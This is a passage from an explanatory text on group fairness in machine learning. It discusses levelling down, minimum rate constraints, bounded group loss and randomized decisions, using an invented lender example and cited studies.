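Philosophers have long objected to strict egalitarianism because it can be satisfied by making the better-off worse off, with no benefit to anyone. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that methods for group fairness routinely achieve equality this way. In the earlier example of equalized odds with a yes-or-no predictor, the correction raised the well-predicted group's error rate from 10% to 30% and changed nothing for the other group.

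Under demographic parity, who bears the burden of the correction depends on whether the lender must refuse some applicants to approve others. If it has money for only 563 loans per 1,000 applicants, it can't lend to 47 more people in the smaller group without refusing 47 in the larger. If it has more money, it could approve those 47 without refusing anyone extra in the larger group. In that case, it turns away people who score between 0.50 and 0.55 only because doing so narrows the gap in approval rates with little loss of accuracy.

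Mittelstadt and colleagues explain that a parity condition requires two rates to match but doesn't specify what the rate should be. Developers usually choose the most accurate model that satisfies the condition. Changing uncertain decisions reduces accuracy the least, and every group has some, so the most accurate model usually raises one group's rate and lowers the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran Fairlearn's introductory example, which uses the exponentiated gradient reduction, on American income data with somewhat deeper decision trees. The better-off group's rate fell whether they equalized approval rates, true positive rates or true negative rates. They acknowledge that a falling rate alone doesn't prove the loss was avoidable, so they also tested rules that leave the better-off group alone.

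Correcting a predictor for fairness can make every group worse off, rather than helping one group at another's expense. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a study of computer vision in which most fairness methods reduced the average share of positive cases detected in every group. In cancer screening, that would mean missing more tumors to equalize a statistic between two groups.

Under a legal settlement, Meta changed its ad delivery to reduce demographic differences in who saw certain ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the change improved the compliance figures but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. The settlement did not prohibit reducing the total number of people reached.

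Few egalitarians value equality alone, but a loss to the better-off can be justified on other grounds, most plainly scarcity. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) separates losses that a limited budget makes unavoidable from those that arise because a fairness method changes the total number of approvals. The objection applies only to the second kind.

Another defense is that a loss can create pressure for change. Hardt and colleagues see equalized odds as an incentive to improve predictions for the worst-served group. Mittelstadt and colleagues draw a parallel with Benton County, Oregon, which suspended all marriage licenses during the dispute over same-sex marriage, a step many gay and lesbian residents saw as support. But that step was deliberate and temporary. A fairness toolkit lowers a group's rate automatically, and nobody may notice the drop if the toolkit reports only the remaining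 gap.

### Setting a floor

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which require every group to reach a chosen approval rate or detection rate. Since lowering another group's rate doesn't help to meet the minimum, the method has no reason to do it. The lender's options, again per 1,000 applicants, would be:

| Rule | Cut-offs (larger, smaller) | Approval rates | Lose a loan | Gain a loan | Error rate |
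|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.50, 0.50 | 62.5%, 37.5% | 0 | 0 | 28.75% |
| Most accurate parity | 0.55, 0.35 | 56.25%, 56.25% | 47 | 47 | 29.69% |
| Minimum of 56.25% | 0.50, 0.35 | 62.5%, 56.25% | 0 | 47 | 29.45% |
| Minimum of 62.5% | 0.50, 0.30 | 62.5%, 62.5% | 0 | 63 | 30.00% |

A minimum of 56.25% helps the smaller group as much as parity does, harms nobody in the larger group and causes fewer mistakes, but it leaves a gap of 6.25 points. Raising the minimum to close that gap causes three more mistakes per 1,000 applicants than the most accurate form of parity. For a lender with enough money, this seems a small increase to accept to avoid taking loans away, although 38 of the 63 new borrowers would default.

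Mittelstadt and colleagues found the same pattern on the income data. Raising women's rate of positive decisions to men's original rate lowered accuracy more than ordinary parity did, while raising it only to the rate women had under ordinary parity lowered accuracy less. They plotted their main trade-off curves on the training data to avoid noise, so the accuracy losses could differ on new people.

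*OxonFair* (2024), a fairness toolkit, can already require a classifier to detect at least 70% of positive cases in every group, or combine a parity condition with a ban on levelling down. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) likewise combines equality with a separate baseline for each group. If the lender used the original approval rates as baselines, it would get the result in the last row of the table.

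Not everyone will accept a floor for each group as a substitute for equality between groups. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) argue in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* that group criteria test whether a system's departures from a just distribution fall unfairly on some groups. Suppose the floor requires at least 90% of each group to receive enough of some benefit, and 90% of one group and 100% of another do. Someone who thinks 90% is enough can accept this, but someone who sees the difference itself as a sign of injustice still needs an equality test.

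### Capping each group's error

Bounded group loss puts the limit on mistakes instead of approvals. In their 2019 work on regression, Agarwal and colleagues minimize the overall loss while keeping each group's average loss at or below a cap $\zeta_a$:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\,\ell(Y,f(X)) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(Y,f(X))\mid A=a]\le\zeta_a \ \text{ for every } a.$$

Making predictions worse for the best-served group can't help to meet the other groups' caps, so this condition gives no reason to level down.

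The reduction is simpler than the one for parity. With a price $\lambda_a$ on exceeding group $a$'s cap, and $p_a$ for the group's share of the data, each round trains an ordinary model in which every member of the group has the weight

$$1+\frac{\lambda_a}{p_a}.$$

In a group that makes up a quarter of the data, a Lagrange multiplier of 0.5 gives each person three times the weight of someone whose group has a multiplier of zero. The algorithm doesn't change the outcomes in the training data. It raises the multiplier for groups whose loss exceeds its cap, and again returns a mixture of models.

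When no model in the class can meet the caps, the algorithm reports failure. Agarwal and colleagues consider this useful because it shows the developer that the group in question needs more data or better features. Their experiments covered only demographic parity, so they don't show how well the caps work in practice.

Caps are mainly useful for retraining. If a lender has fixed scores and a separate cut-off for each group, giving one group's mistakes more weight doesn't change that group's best cut-off. The invented lender's error rate is 28.75% in both groups, and no rule based on its scores can do better for either. Weights matter when groups have to share a model that can't fit all of them well.

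Combining a cap with parity can also reduce the total number of loans. If the lender requires equal approval rates and an error rate of at most 30% in each group, the only cut-offs that meet both requirements are 0.60 and 0.40. Error then rises by 1.25 points in both groups, but 94 people in the larger group lose their loans and only 31 in the smaller group gain one.

### Decisions by lot

In the eight-applicant example, the reduction's mixture approves people with fair credit records two thirds of the time. Two applicants with the same fair record therefore get different answers with probability 2 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 44%. The lender can't point to anything in the refused applicant's file that explains the difference. If the lender draws again for each application, the refused applicant also has a reason to keep applying.

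Retraining can make individual outcomes even less predictable. *When mitigating bias is unfair* (Krco, Laugel and colleagues, 2023) fitted several fairness methods ten times each and counted the people whose decisions differed from those of an uncorrected neural network. On the income data, the exponentiated gradient reduction changed 18.9% of decisions in an average run, but only 0.06% of people were affected in every run. The group cut-offs of Hardt and colleagues changed 8.6% of decisions on average, and 8.5% of people were affected in every run. Three other data sets showed a similar contrast, though on COMPAS almost all of the reduction's changes recurred. These figures don't isolate the effect of random decisions, because the reduction also trained new models while the cut-offs adjusted the existing one.

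Still, random decisions can achieve exact parity where no fixed rule does so at a reasonable cost, as with the eight applicants. They also give equal chances to applicants the lender can't tell apart, which is easier to defend than choosing among them by file number.

Fixed rules can be arbitrary too. Krco and colleagues tuned several methods to similar accuracy and fairness and found that, on every data set, fewer than 9% of the people affected by at least one method were affected by all of them. Whoever chooses the method therefore decides, often unknowingly, who gains and who loses.

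A lottery should be used only in close cases. Hertweck and colleagues imagine a bank clerk who tosses a coin for every loan. The clerk would approve about the same share of applicants in each group, but would ignore whether applicants could repay.

A lender can limit the harm by allowing a small gap between the groups, which often removes the need for random decisions, as it did for the invented lender under equalized odds. Where some randomness remains, the lender can make a single draw for each applicant and store it, so that applying again doesn't help. It can also publish how many decisions depend on chance. For the invented lender, exact equalized odds left the decisions for about 29 per 1,000 applicants to chance, all from the smaller group. More informative scores would also reduce the number of ties.

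### Should the rates be equal at all?

Some researchers oppose equalizing error rates at all, and Cruz and Hardt cite Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who wrote on the cost of fairness in 2017, as an example. The running example illustrates the case against it. With one cut-off at 0.5, the lender gives the same answer to everyone with the same chance of repaying. It still approves good payers in the smaller group less often, because they tend to have lower scores. Unequal error rates therefore don't prove that the lender held one group to a higher standard, and equalizing them requires it to use different standards for the two groups.

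This argument is strong if the scores are accurate and the recorded outcome is the right one to predict. Defenders of parity often doubt the second condition. At the Ontario college, for example, the "unsuccessful" label covers students who failed, ran out of money or transferred elsewhere. McConvey and colleagues point out that every error rate they report depends on this definition. Demographic parity doesn't use the label, which makes it attractive when the records are suspect, but it doesn't specify which members of a group should gain.

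Groups with equal approval rates may still differ in outcomes people care about, such as how much money they are lent. Pichler and colleagues also note that the same income prediction can be used to assess credit or to set taxes. A high prediction helps someone get credit but raises their taxes, so a correction that raises a group's predicted incomes could help or harm the group.

Some researchers use unequal rates between groups to diagnose a problem without aiming to equalize them. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept parity measures for this purpose but object to using them to choose which model to deploy. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a steep trade-off between accuracy and fairness may indicate poor data, and that in some settings the best response may not be technological.

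An organization that buys its model may be unable to act on such a diagnosis. McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for cases where the measures on the organization's dashboard converge while the mistakes people experience persist or get worse. Their evidence comes from one college and a model built to imitate the vendor's, so it doesn't show how common this is. Very small groups are another difficulty. Only 154 students in the records had a gender listed as something other than male or female, or had no gender listed. The test set, a quarter of the records, would contain about 39 of them, so changing one prediction would move the group's rate by about 2.6 percentage points.
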